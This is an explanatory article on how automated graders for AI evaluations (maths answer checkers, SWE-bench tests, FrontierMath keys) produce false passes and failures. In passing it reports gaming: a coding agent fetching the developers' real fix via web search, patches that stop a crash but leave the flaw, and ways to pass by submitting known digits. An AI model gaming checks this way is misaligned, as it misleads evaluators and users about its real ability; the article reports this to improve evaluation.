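# Grading AI on tasks with checkable answers: how the checks are built and how they go wrong

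## What a checkable task is and how its grader can be wrong

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that people give to an AI system to measure what it can do. In many evaluations, a program marks the results by comparing the answer to a maths question with an answer key, running a piece of software against tests, or handing a proof to a proof checker. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that automated marking can handle large numbers of results and applies the same standard to every model. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) describes how AI laboratories promote new models with their results on coding tasks and how companies use the same results to choose which tools to buy.

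A task is checkable when it has a right answer, or a test of rightness, that doesn't depend on the grader's opinion. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, as the first property of such tasks and speed of checking as the second. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets a practical standard for agreement: two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. The beauty of a poem or painting isn't checkable in this sense because judgments of it rest on social norms and personal sentiment, as *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) notes, so two careful judges can disagree without either being wrong.

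With a checkable task the verdict itself can be mistaken. To see how, it helps to follow two tasks from beginning to end.

### A maths question

A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a defined criterion of success. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A pirate searches seven islands, each with a 1/5 chance of holding treasure, and the model must give the probability that exactly four of them do. The task statement is the text of the problem, along with any files the model receives. The reference answer, which the evaluation treats as correct, is 448/15625. It follows from the binomial formula, since there are 35 ways to choose four islands out of seven and each choice has probability (1/5)⁴ × (4/5)³.

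The harness is the software that sets up the task, runs the model, applies the grader and records the result. The grader is whatever turns a submission into a pass or a fail. In this case the model's response contained the formula, a short Python calculation and a final answer of 0.028672 inside a "box", a typesetting command that marks the answer for the grader. For a maths question, the grader usually extracts the answer, here the characters 0.028672, discards the rest of the response and compares the answer with the reference. The harness repeats this for every question and reports the share of passes as the score.

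The decimal 0.028672 equals 448/15625 exactly, but two of the three graders that Cai and colleagues applied to this response rejected it. One was a rule-based checker, a program that compares answers by fixed rules, and the paper describes it as testing numeric equivalence. The other was a small model judge, a language model that decides whether a submission is correct. The third grader, Math-Verify, is a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions mean the same thing, and it accepted the answer.

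Graders vary with the subject, even within one project. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) grades one set of questions by exact string match, mathematics with Math-Verify, trivia and medical questions with a model judge, and short programs by running them against test cases. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, and outputs yes or no. Other papers call any of these graders a verifier, a checker or an autograder.

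### A code repair

A program repair can be written in more than one correct way, so the grader runs the repaired program. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company has since stopped using it because of flawed tests and leaked tasks, but its grading procedure is still a clear example.

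One of its tasks, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces, comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The harness gives the model the text of that report as the task statement, along with access to SymPy's code. The model edits the files and submits the edit, called a patch.

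The hidden tests, which the model does not see, take the place of a reference answer. They come in two groups:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and pass once the project's own developers have made their repair. For this task the new test runs kernS on the reported input and checks that the result equals 2*x/(x-1).
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the developers' repair. They guard against a patch that cures one fault and breaks something else.

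The grader counts the task as resolved only if both groups pass. The developers' repair is the reference solution, a worked solution known to satisfy the grader. For code repairs, it is also called the gold patch. The grader doesn't extract an answer from the model's prose, so a closing message that the bug is gone doesn't affect the result. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

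### False passes and false failures

A false pass occurs when the grader accepts a wrong submission, and a false failure when it rejects a right one, as happened to the treasure answer. Cai and colleagues also give an example of a false pass. The reference answer was −50, and the response contained a long string of empty answer boxes. The model judge gave it full marks, while the rule-based checker and Math-Verify both rejected it.

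Suppose that a model attempts 20 tasks, once each, and that somebody later establishes the truth about every submission:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission is right | 10 | 2 false failures | 12 |
| Submission is wrong | 1 false pass | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The pass rate is the share of submissions the grader accepts, here 11 of 20, or 55%. The solve rate is the share of tasks the model actually solved, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Evaluations publish the pass rate, but readers usually want the solve rate. The two rates can match by accident even when some verdicts are wrong. With one more false pass in the table, the grader would accept 12 submissions and both rates would be 60%, but four of the 20 verdicts would be wrong.

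Error rates need a stated denominator. In the table, the grader accepts 1 of the 8 wrong submissions, a false-pass rate, P(accept | wrong), of 12.5%. It rejects 2 of the 12 right ones, a false-failure rate, P(reject | right), of about 17%. Cai and colleagues define the rates this way, and so does *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of graders that supply rewards for training. Someone who inspects only the rejected submissions finds that 2 of the 9 were right, or 22%. Both kinds of figure appear in the literature, and they are not comparable. An evaluator who knows the false-pass and false-failure rates can estimate the solve rate from the pass rate.

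Gupta and Joshi call a grader's errors random if their probability depends only on whether the submission is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some property of the response, such as its format. Systematic errors can distort a comparison between models. For example, a checker that rejects decimals lowers the score of a model that usually writes decimals more than the score of an equally able model that writes fractions, and adding more questions of the same kind will not close the gap.

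Papers differ in what they mean by "positive" and "negative". Most treat acceptance as the positive result, so a false positive is a false pass. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced proofs, for example, a false positive is the acceptance of a proof with an error in it, and a false negative is the rejection of a proof that experts have verified. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) reverses the terms. Its system searches each step of a proof for flaws and treats finding one as the positive result, so a "false positive" is the rejection of a valid step or proof. OpenAI used the term in a third way when it described how it screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified. Its "false-positive rate" concerned sound tasks that the screening threw out, not model submissions.

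### Where an error can enter

Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter the grading of a model in training: the reference, the extraction and settings, the checker, and the model's access to its surroundings. The same four apply equally to evaluations. The task statement is a fifth source of error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, found that incomplete and misleading task statements were among the benchmark's main faults.

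1. The reference answer may be wrong or incomplete. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", an example from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a list of famous players would help the grader, but a correct name could easily be missing from it.
2. The task statement may leave out something that the grader requires. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at the command line, in which the model had to write a script. The statement gave no location for the file, and the tests looked for it in one particular place.
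3. The extraction or configuration may be at fault. If the model writes its answer in a sentence and the grader looks only inside a box, the grader has nothing to compare. Settings matter too: Gupta and Joshi report that two configurations of a single maths library gave different verdicts on the same answers.
4. The check itself may be too strict or too lax. In the treasure question the extraction worked and the comparison failed. With the empty boxes, the model judge accepted a response that had no answer to compare.
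5. The environment in which the model works may interfere. OpenAI found in 2024 that the software environments for SWE-bench, the larger collection from which it drew SWE-bench Verified, were sometimes hard to set up reliably, so that tests failed whatever the model had done. The opposite error arises when the environment contains the solution. Researchers at Northwestern University ran coding agents on 112 real security bugs, an experiment reported in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), and one agent with web search fetched the developers' actual repair within its first four tool calls.

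Some wrong verdicts fit under two of these headings. The author could fix the Terminal-Bench failure either by adding the script's location to the task statement or by making the tests accept the script wherever the model puts it. Whether the statement or the tests were wrong depends on what the author wanted to measure.

### What a check stands in for

No grader tests directly for what its author wants. The kernS test runs only one input, so the grader would accept a patch that got that input right but failed on similar inputs that no other test covers. The test is a stand-in for "the bug is gone", and a reasonable one here, since the reported bug concerned exactly that input.

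The Northwestern experiment shows how much two checks of the same repair can differ. Many security-repair benchmarks check only whether the input that used to crash the program still does. The researchers also ran the tests that each project's maintainers had written for the real repair. For one bug in PHP, one patch corrected the logic as the maintainers had, while another raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual. The second patch stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP ought to handle, yet both patches passed PHP's existing tests. Across all the bugs, Help Net Security reports, the newest of three generations of Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time and passed the maintainers' tests about 61% of the time. The maintainers' tests are the better measure of a correct repair, but grading with them can still go wrong. In one case an agent wrote a correct repair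 and added its own test, which clashed with the maintainers' test file, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

Proof checkers come closest to certainty, but even they can't confirm that a problem was stated correctly. In the language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, which is the claim as someone has written it in Lean. The kernel can't check whether that statement matches the problem its author had in mind, or whether the original problem was sound.

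Whether a grader is right to pass or fail a submission depends on the stated aim of the task. Gupta and Joshi define false passes and false failures against the reward that the designer intends, and they point out that this already involves a choice. A model that reaches the correct final answer through faulty steps deserves to pass if the aim is a correct answer, but not if the aim is valid reasoning. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution did, and the grader failed it. That failure was false if the task was to help the customer, but fair if the task was to follow the procedure its designers foresaw.

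The choice of stand-in can also change what people measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic marking favours abilities that are easy for a machine to score over those of real interest. It advises evaluators to treat automation as a design decision that needs its own justification.

### What the errors affect

OpenAI writes in its July 2026 audit that it uses capability measurements to inform decisions on deployment and safety, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking severe risks from its models. It adds that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The audit's stated aim, which matches the two-by-two table, is for failures to reflect real limits of the model and passes to reflect complete and valid solutions.

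Whether false failures or false passes do more harm depends on the decision being made. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of risk for acting autonomously, and found that faulty tasks made models look weaker than they were. False failures are the greater danger there, because a model could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. False passes are worse for a company that wants to repair security holes. The Northwestern researchers call a patch that blocks the crash but leaves the flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", because the software's owner stops looking for the hole.

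## Writing the task and establishing the right answer

Someone has to write the question and decide what counts as a right answer before choosing a grader. Later stages can't correct a mistake made here. For example, if the reference answer is wrong, even a grader that compares answers perfectly will fail every correct submission.

### Where the right answer comes from

The cheapest way to get tasks is to copy questions and answers from textbooks, contests and websites, which can supply thousands of them. Any misprints in the originals carry over. Another risk is contamination, where the task or its solution was in the model's training data, so a right answer may come from memory.

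Evaluators can instead pay experts to write new questions. The research organisation Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred advanced maths problems. More than 60 mathematicians took part, and every problem had to be new and unpublished (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and those in Tier 4 are at research level.

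New questions protect against contamination only while they stay private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to much of it, including all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI holds back the rest so that it can compare results on the two parts. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in the shared part of Tiers 1–3 and 42% of those in the held-out part. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

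An expert's answer still needs checking. A second expert can read the author's solution fairly quickly, but may follow the same reasoning and miss a mistake in it. It is safer for several people to solve the problem from the statement alone and then compare answers, but the time this takes rises quickly with difficulty. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. At eight hours each, two independent solutions to 350 problems would take 5,600 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one mathematician.

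For some problems, nobody needs to know the answer in advance, because a program can test whether a submission has the required property. The effort then goes into writing the program and making sure it works.

### What makes a good question

A good question has one defensible reading. The answer to the treasure question in the previous section is 448/15625 only if finding treasure on one island doesn't change the odds on the next. Most readers would assume this, so the question is fair, but a harder problem may depend on several such assumptions, and two competent solvers may make different ones. Coding tasks have the equivalent fault when the task statement doesn't match the hidden tests.

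The question should also have only one answer, though that answer can have equivalent forms, such as the fraction and the decimal in the treasure question. For "Find a prime factor of 30", 2, 3 and 5 are all correct. The author can ask for the largest prime factor instead, or write a grader that tests whether the submission is prime and divides 30.

The right answer has to be hard to guess. If a model solves a share *s* of the questions and guesses the rest with probability *g* of being right, its expected pass rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*. A model that solves 40% of a test with four options per question would pass about 55% of it. Besiroglu and colleagues limit *g* to 1% for FrontierMath, whose answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects. The reviewers also look for shortcuts that would let a model avoid the mathematics.

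Even a 1% chance of guessing correctly can be too high when an evaluator runs a model repeatedly and counts a problem as solved if any run succeeds. With 32 independent guesses at 1% each, the chance of at least one correct guess is 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times for *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), and defended this way of counting by arguing that random guessing scores roughly zero on the benchmark, well under the 1% limit.

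Finally, the task statement should specify the type of answer required. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reproduces FrontierMath's prompt, which specifies the type for each problem. The model submits a short Python function that takes no input, runs for at most 30 seconds and returns an object of that type, often an integer or an expression in the SymPy library. The grader can then check the answer without searching for it in the model's prose, and the prompt makes clear whether a decimal is acceptable.

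### The errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath was designed to meet most of these requirements. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI also commissioned second reviews of a random subsample, in which reviewers found errors that needed correction in about 1 in 20 problems. Besiroglu and colleagues described this as comparable to the error rate in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. They planned to reduce FrontierMath's error rate with more expert review and a bounty for reporting mistakes.

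In October 2025 Epoch AI said its original estimate of the error rate was 7%. It named three kinds of error: fatal ambiguities in the problem statement, mistakes in the answer key, and faults in the verification script, the program that grades the answer. It then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

An error in the grader can be fixed by re-grading stored answers, but an error in the problem statement means running the models again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one repair of each kind in January 2026. For the problem with a faulty grader, Epoch AI re-graded the stored answers and found that five model configurations had been right. For the problem with a faulty statement, the models had answered a different question, so Epoch AI ran the corrected version on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two configurations solved it.

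Epoch AI then used AI models to help review the whole benchmark. On 11 May 2026 it announced, in a notice on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. Version 2 followed on 12 June:

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 | Share affected |
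|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The final count of 147 was more than the one-third reported in the first notice, so the later work must have added problems to the list as well as checking those already flagged. Tier 4 had a slightly lower share of faulty problems but lost far more of them outright, 14% against less than 2%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and doesn't sort them by type.

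The second reviews of 2024 had greatly underestimated how many problems were faulty. Such a review counts only the errors reviewers notice, and they may notice few on problems that take hours or days to solve. If the two figures cover the same kinds of error, the reviewers caught roughly one faulty problem in eight.

### How the errors changed the scores

Epoch AI reports that all models scored higher on version 2, while the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led at the release, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The general rise suggests that the errors had mostly caused correct answers to fail. The benchmark's design makes this likely, because its answers are hard to guess and an incorrect submission will rarely match a wrong key by accident. A false pass requires the model to make the same mistake as the key's author or to exploit a faulty script.

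Rankings can stay the same even when this many problems are faulty. Suppose that every model fails every faulty problem, and that the faults are unrelated to difficulty. If 42% of problems are faulty, a model that can solve 88% of sound problems passes 51% of the benchmark (0.58 × 88%), and one that can solve 76% passes 44%. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 12 points to 7, and no model can score above 58%. A reader of the old scores would have underestimated both the models' ability and the differences between them.

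It is harder to say how much any one model gained. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that draws on a secondary leaderboard, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. The corrections can hardly account for the whole increase. The old score corresponds to 17 of the tier's 48 private problems, and version 2 has 41. Even if the model had solved none of the seven problems Epoch AI removed, and then solved all 12 that Epoch AI corrected, it would have reached 29 of 41, or 71%. Chance or different settings probably contributed something, and Digital Applied treats the comparison as only a rough guide.

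The errors also undermined a forecast. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled its runs of many models and found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, had been solved in at least one run. It guessed that with more runs of the same models, this share would level off below 70%. After allowing 10% for faulty problems, it concluded that about 20% were likely too hard for the models of the time. But 43% of the problems in those tiers had errors, so faulty problems could have made up all the unsolved ones. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 problems, close to the 125 that no run had solved, though the two groups may not be the same.

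### Humanity's Last Exam

Other benchmarks of very hard questions have similar problems. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested its agents on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent benchmark of expert-level questions. It then had a team of biology and chemistry experts evaluate the answers and the accompanying reasoning. The post *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 33%. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a subset of questions that both people and its AI tools had validated.

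FrontierMath's 42% is the share of problems that Epoch AI had to correct or remove, while the 29% is the share of answers that FutureHouse found to conflict with published evidence. A proof or calculation can usually settle who is right in mathematics, but published papers in biology and chemistry can be wrong, or can describe different conditions from those in the question, so some of the contradicted answers may be defensible. Those questions would still be poor ones, because two well-read experts could reasonably give different answers. The 29% also covers only two subjects, so it can't be applied to the whole exam.

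FutureHouse believes the errors arose from the incentive used to build the benchmark. Rewarding questions that current models fail would have this effect. Suppose question writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and models can solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The organisers discard the 760 that the models solve, leaving 190. They also keep practically all of the 50 with wrong keys, since a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. This filtering alone raises the share of questions with wrong keys from 5% to about 21%.

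As models improve on a fixed benchmark, they solve more of the sound questions, so faulty questions make up a growing share of the ones they still fail. An evaluator can find errors with less effort by starting with the questions that the best models get wrong.

### When strong models agree against the key

Among those questions, the most suspicious are the ones where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Two models are very unlikely to arrive at the same wrong twelve-digit number by chance, for example, so either both are right or something has led them into the same mistake.

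How strongly this counts against the key depends on how often models share mistakes. Suppose that a reviewer expects 5% of keys to be wrong, and that two models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Suppose also that when a key is wrong, there is a 40% chance that both models find the true answer, and that when a key is right, there is a 1% chance that both give the same wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the key is wrong is

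0.05 × 0.40 / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 68%.

If the chance of a shared mistake is 5% instead of 1%, the probability that the key is wrong falls to about 30%, so the key is still more likely to be right. The warning is worth following up in both cases, because the probability that the key is wrong was only 5% before it.

Models probably share some mistakes, because they learn from overlapping material and may have picked up the same false claim or the same habit of overlooking a special case. Epoch AI divided its FrontierMath runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 140 of the 165 solved problems had been solved by at least two groups. It concluded that models have rather similar skills, even when they come from different developers. That evidence concerns right answers, but models with similar strengths may well have similar weaknesses. If they do, adding a third or fourth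 model to the vote gives less new information than adding another independent mathematician.

Agreement among models also doesn't show which part of a question is wrong. One of FrontierMath's public sample problems contained an error in its statement, and several models answered 281718171540, which Epoch AI later confirmed was correct for the problem as written. The remedy was to correct the statement, because replacing the key with the models' answer would have kept a problem the author never meant to ask.

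Replacing keys with whatever answer the strongest models agree on would also make the evaluation circular, because those models' scores would rise whether or not the new keys were correct. FrontierMath's scores did rise after an AI-assisted review, so the human review that followed was important. In a sound procedure, reviewers use the models to choose which questions to examine, and a person then solves each one from the statement, ideally without seeing the existing key or the models' answer.

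This method misses some errors. If a published answer is wrong and the models have memorised it, their answers will match the key. If a problem is too hard for every model, their answers will vary without converging on one. For these questions, the evaluator still depends on human experts.

### Problems whose answer nobody knows

An evaluator can avoid answer keys by choosing problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding a whole-number solution to a polynomial equation may be infeasible, but a program can quickly check a proposed solution by substituting the numbers. Researchers call this difference the generator–verifier gap. It lets evaluators use unsolved problems as tasks, and a model can't have memorised their solutions because nobody has published any.

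*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems from eight areas of applied and computational mathematics. Its graders compare numbers to high precision or check whether a submission meets a list of constraints. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) count 101 problems and describe three classes: finding an exact formula for a quantity, improving on the best known value, and constructing an object that may not exist.

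When the task is to find an exact formula for a number, the check can accept a wrong answer. For example, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 1.6449, and its exact value is π²/6. When the exact formula is unknown, the grader has only the decimal value, to many digits, and accepts a formula that reproduces it. A match is strong evidence but not proof, and HorizonMath, as quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes accepted formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven". A model could also pass by typing in the known digits or submitting a procedure that computes them. HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers, but that model's mistakes can still cause a false pass or a false failure.

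Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in July 2026 with 50 problems, each of which has its own checking program. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board kept only those of real interest to the field. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that some of the programs check for strong numerical evidence instead of full proof. For example, experts believe that nobody can factor certain large integers within a certain time without a general breakthrough, so a model that factors them in that time has probably made such a breakthrough. Epoch AI counts a solution in its headline results only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

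These programs need testing, but the problems have no known solutions to test them with. Epoch AI instead runs them on variants of the problems, which mathematicians have already solved, and has people and AI models review the code. It still had to withdraw two problems in July 2026 because their programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity", according to Adamczewski and Bloom. That would have caused false failures, which are especially hard to notice on an open problem because when every model fails, the natural explanation is that the problem is hard.

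Some of the problems may also have no solution. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. One task amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a long-standing claim about four-dimensional spheres, so it is impossible if the conjecture is true. From rough guesses about each problem, Epoch AI estimates that very likely at least 5 of the 50 problems (10%) and probably fewer than 20 (40%) are unsolvable. Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for the benchmark, partly because it retires each problem once somebody has solved it.

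Writing problems and programs to check the answers is expensive, but most of the expense comes at the start. Epoch AI's main cost is paying mathematicians to do this work, and it sells access to the programs to recover some of the money. Once a program exists, it can grade any number of models. The First Proof project instead relies on experts to grade written proofs of results that its contributors have proved but not published. In its second round, thirty experts refereed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. The organisers would have to repeat that effort for every new system.

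The need for a checkable object also restricts the subject matter. Epoch AI acknowledges that its problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory, that many important questions can't appear in the benchmark, and that AI may be especially well suited to the kind that can. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. Adamczewski and Bloom cover some of these in a separate benchmark by accepting a formal proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so a model can complete the task even if the conjecture is false.

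## Checking a final answer by rule

The simplest grader for a question with a short answer is a rule-based checker, which runs in a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing. The main difficulty is that the same quantity can be written in many ways. A model can write one half as 1/2, 0.5 or 50%, or as `\frac{1}{2}` in LaTeX, the typesetting language that models normally use for mathematics, and the checker has to treat them all as the same answer.

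### From the model's output to a verdict

The checker starts by extracting the final answer. Cai and colleagues tell the model to put its result in a box, and their checker reads the last box. If the model boxes the right answer and then boxes another number while double-checking its work, the checker compares the wrong one. A checker that instead searches the whole response for the reference answer will pass a model that lists several candidates, as long as one of them matches. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

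Next, the checker normalises the answer by removing formatting, such as spaces, dollar signs and commands that only change the size of a bracket. Removing too little can make a right answer fail because of a full stop at the end, while removing too much loses part of the meaning. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a checker that compares text will treat as different. Deleting the units doesn't help, because 180 still differs from 3 and the wrong answer "3 minutes" would now match "3 hours".

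The checker then parses the answer, turning its characters into a mathematical object such as a fraction or a set. Some notation is ambiguous. For example, (0, 1) can be a point or an interval, and a parser that multiplies neighbouring terms reads the mixed number "2 1/2" as 2 × 1/2, or 1. The parser may also stop with an error, leaving nothing to compare.

A checker usually compares the text first. Identical strings pass, but a checker that stops there marks 0.5 wrong when the reference answer is 1/2. The treasure question probably failed this way. The rule-based checker was meant to test numeric equivalence, but Cai and colleagues also describe it as an exact match that requires a fraction, which would explain why it rejected the decimal.

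If the strings differ, the checker can compare the answers as numbers and allow a small difference. With a relative tolerance *t*, it accepts an answer *a* against a reference *r* if

|*a* − *r*| ≤ *t* × |*r*|.

If *t* is 1 in 10,000, the margin for a right answer of 1,000 is 0.1, so 1,001 fails. The margin grows to 1 when the right answer is 10,000, so 10,001 passes, even though it is wrong if the question asks for a count. The same tolerance can also be too strict. On the treasure question, it accepts 0.02867 but rejects 0.0287, which a person might consider a sensible rounding.

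The last comparison is symbolic. The checker subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero, which shows, for instance, that (*x* + 1)² equals *x*² + 2*x* + 1. This can fail a right answer if the equality depends on context. Huang and colleagues give the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle but not the same number. The check can also pass an answer that leaves the task undone. If the task is to factorise *x*² − 5*x* + 6, a model that repeats the expression will pass, because the expression equals (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). Some simplifications also take too long, so checkers need a time limit.

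A checker that uses all three comparisons normally accepts the answer as soon as one succeeds. Adding a comparison can therefore turn a rejection into a pass but never the reverse, so it removes false failures but may add false passes.

### An audit with rewritten answers

To measure a checker's false failures, someone normally has to decide which of the rejected answers were right. Xin (2026), an independent researcher, avoids this in *Where the Verifier Fails* by rewriting a reference answer without changing its meaning and having the checker compare the two versions. One rewrite adds a full stop, and another replaces `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which only makes the fraction larger on the page. Every rejection is therefore a false failure. Other rewrites change the meaning, for example by changing a number by one, and every acceptance of those is a false pass.

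The audit used 4,990 reference answers, including 2,990 from existing collections of maths problems. Xin generated the other 2,000, mainly because sets and intervals were rare in the collections. Applying 43 kinds of rewrite and running four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts.

Two of the checkers were settings of Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face. The default setting looks for LaTeX, while the other looks only for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third checker was a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, which converts both answers to a standard form before comparing them. The fourth was a cascade that compares the answers as text, then as numbers with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, then symbolically with SymPy.

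| Checker | Rewrites scored | Verdict returned | Accepted, of all scored | Accepted, of verdicts returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 100% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

All the rewrites in the table were correct, so a perfect checker would have accepted every one. Xin set out to explain an earlier figure from a Hugging Face guide. The guide reported that one harness accepted about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed the rejections to LaTeX parsing. The audit shows that such a figure applies only to the checker and set of answers tested.

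Xin reports that acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% "on identical inputs", but the four rows don't cover the same rewrites, because Xin scored each checker only on the forms of answer it was supposed to handle. The string normaliser wasn't scored on sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected all 2,696 of those rewrites. Counting them would lower its acceptance to about 87%, level with the cascade. The same calculation would lower Math-Verify's plain-expression setting to about 42%. When all four rows cover the same rewrites, the spread is just as wide, but the string normaliser no longer leads.

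The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs of reference answer and rewrite. Some of this is expected because the plain-expression setting isn't designed for much of the LaTeX in the test. Even so, an evaluator who reports only that Math-Verify graded the answers omits the setting, which can reverse about half the verdicts on a test like this.

Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the default setting's failures. For instance, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. Xin concludes that most of the trouble comes from tidying strings, which is easy to fix, and little from the mathematics. But the 93.0% partly reflects the make-up of the test, because half of the rewrites were of this kind. The default setting rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and 37.5% of the rewritten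 sets, but there were only 634 rewritten sets. An evaluator whose questions often ask for sets should expect a different pattern.

The cascade also crashed on 12.7% of the correct rewrites, including all the sets and all the unreduced fractions. It accepted the rest. If the harness records crashes as rejections, they count as false failures, but if it leaves them out, the checker appears to accept every correct rewrite.

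The cascade was also the only one of the four to accept answers that were off by one. It passed all 206 of them where the right answer was 10,000 or more, and none of the 1,081 where it was smaller. The overall false-pass rate of 16% would mislead anyone who applied it to a particular benchmark. The cascade would make no such errors on a benchmark with only small answers, but would pass every off-by-one answer on a benchmark with only large whole-number answers.

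The audit can't show how often these errors happen in practice. Its rewrites are synthetic, and models don't produce the 43 kinds in equal numbers, so an acceptance rate of 79.9% doesn't mean that Math-Verify rejects a fifth of the correct answers it receives. Xin did not measure the effect on any model's score and tested only openly available checkers. Xin also worked alone and had to judge which forms each checker should handle, but the code and data are public, so others can repeat the audit. Without the 2,000 generated answers, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the string normaliser.

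### Error rates on real answers

Studies of real model outputs usually report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts. Recall is 1 minus the false-failure rate. In these studies, "right" generally means equivalent to the reference answer, so a mistake in the answer key doesn't count as a checker error.

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four maths collections, gathered 8,000 responses and had GPT-4o label which ones matched the reference answers. Its labels agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000. They ran three widely used checkers, including Math-Verify, on the responses of a strong open reasoning model. Precision was above 99% for all three, but recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on the most difficult collection. On general science questions, Math-Verify accepted only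 47% of the right answers, and Gupta and Joshi give a range of 35% to 58% for the checkers in the study. Science answers more often contain words and units, which fixed rules handle badly.

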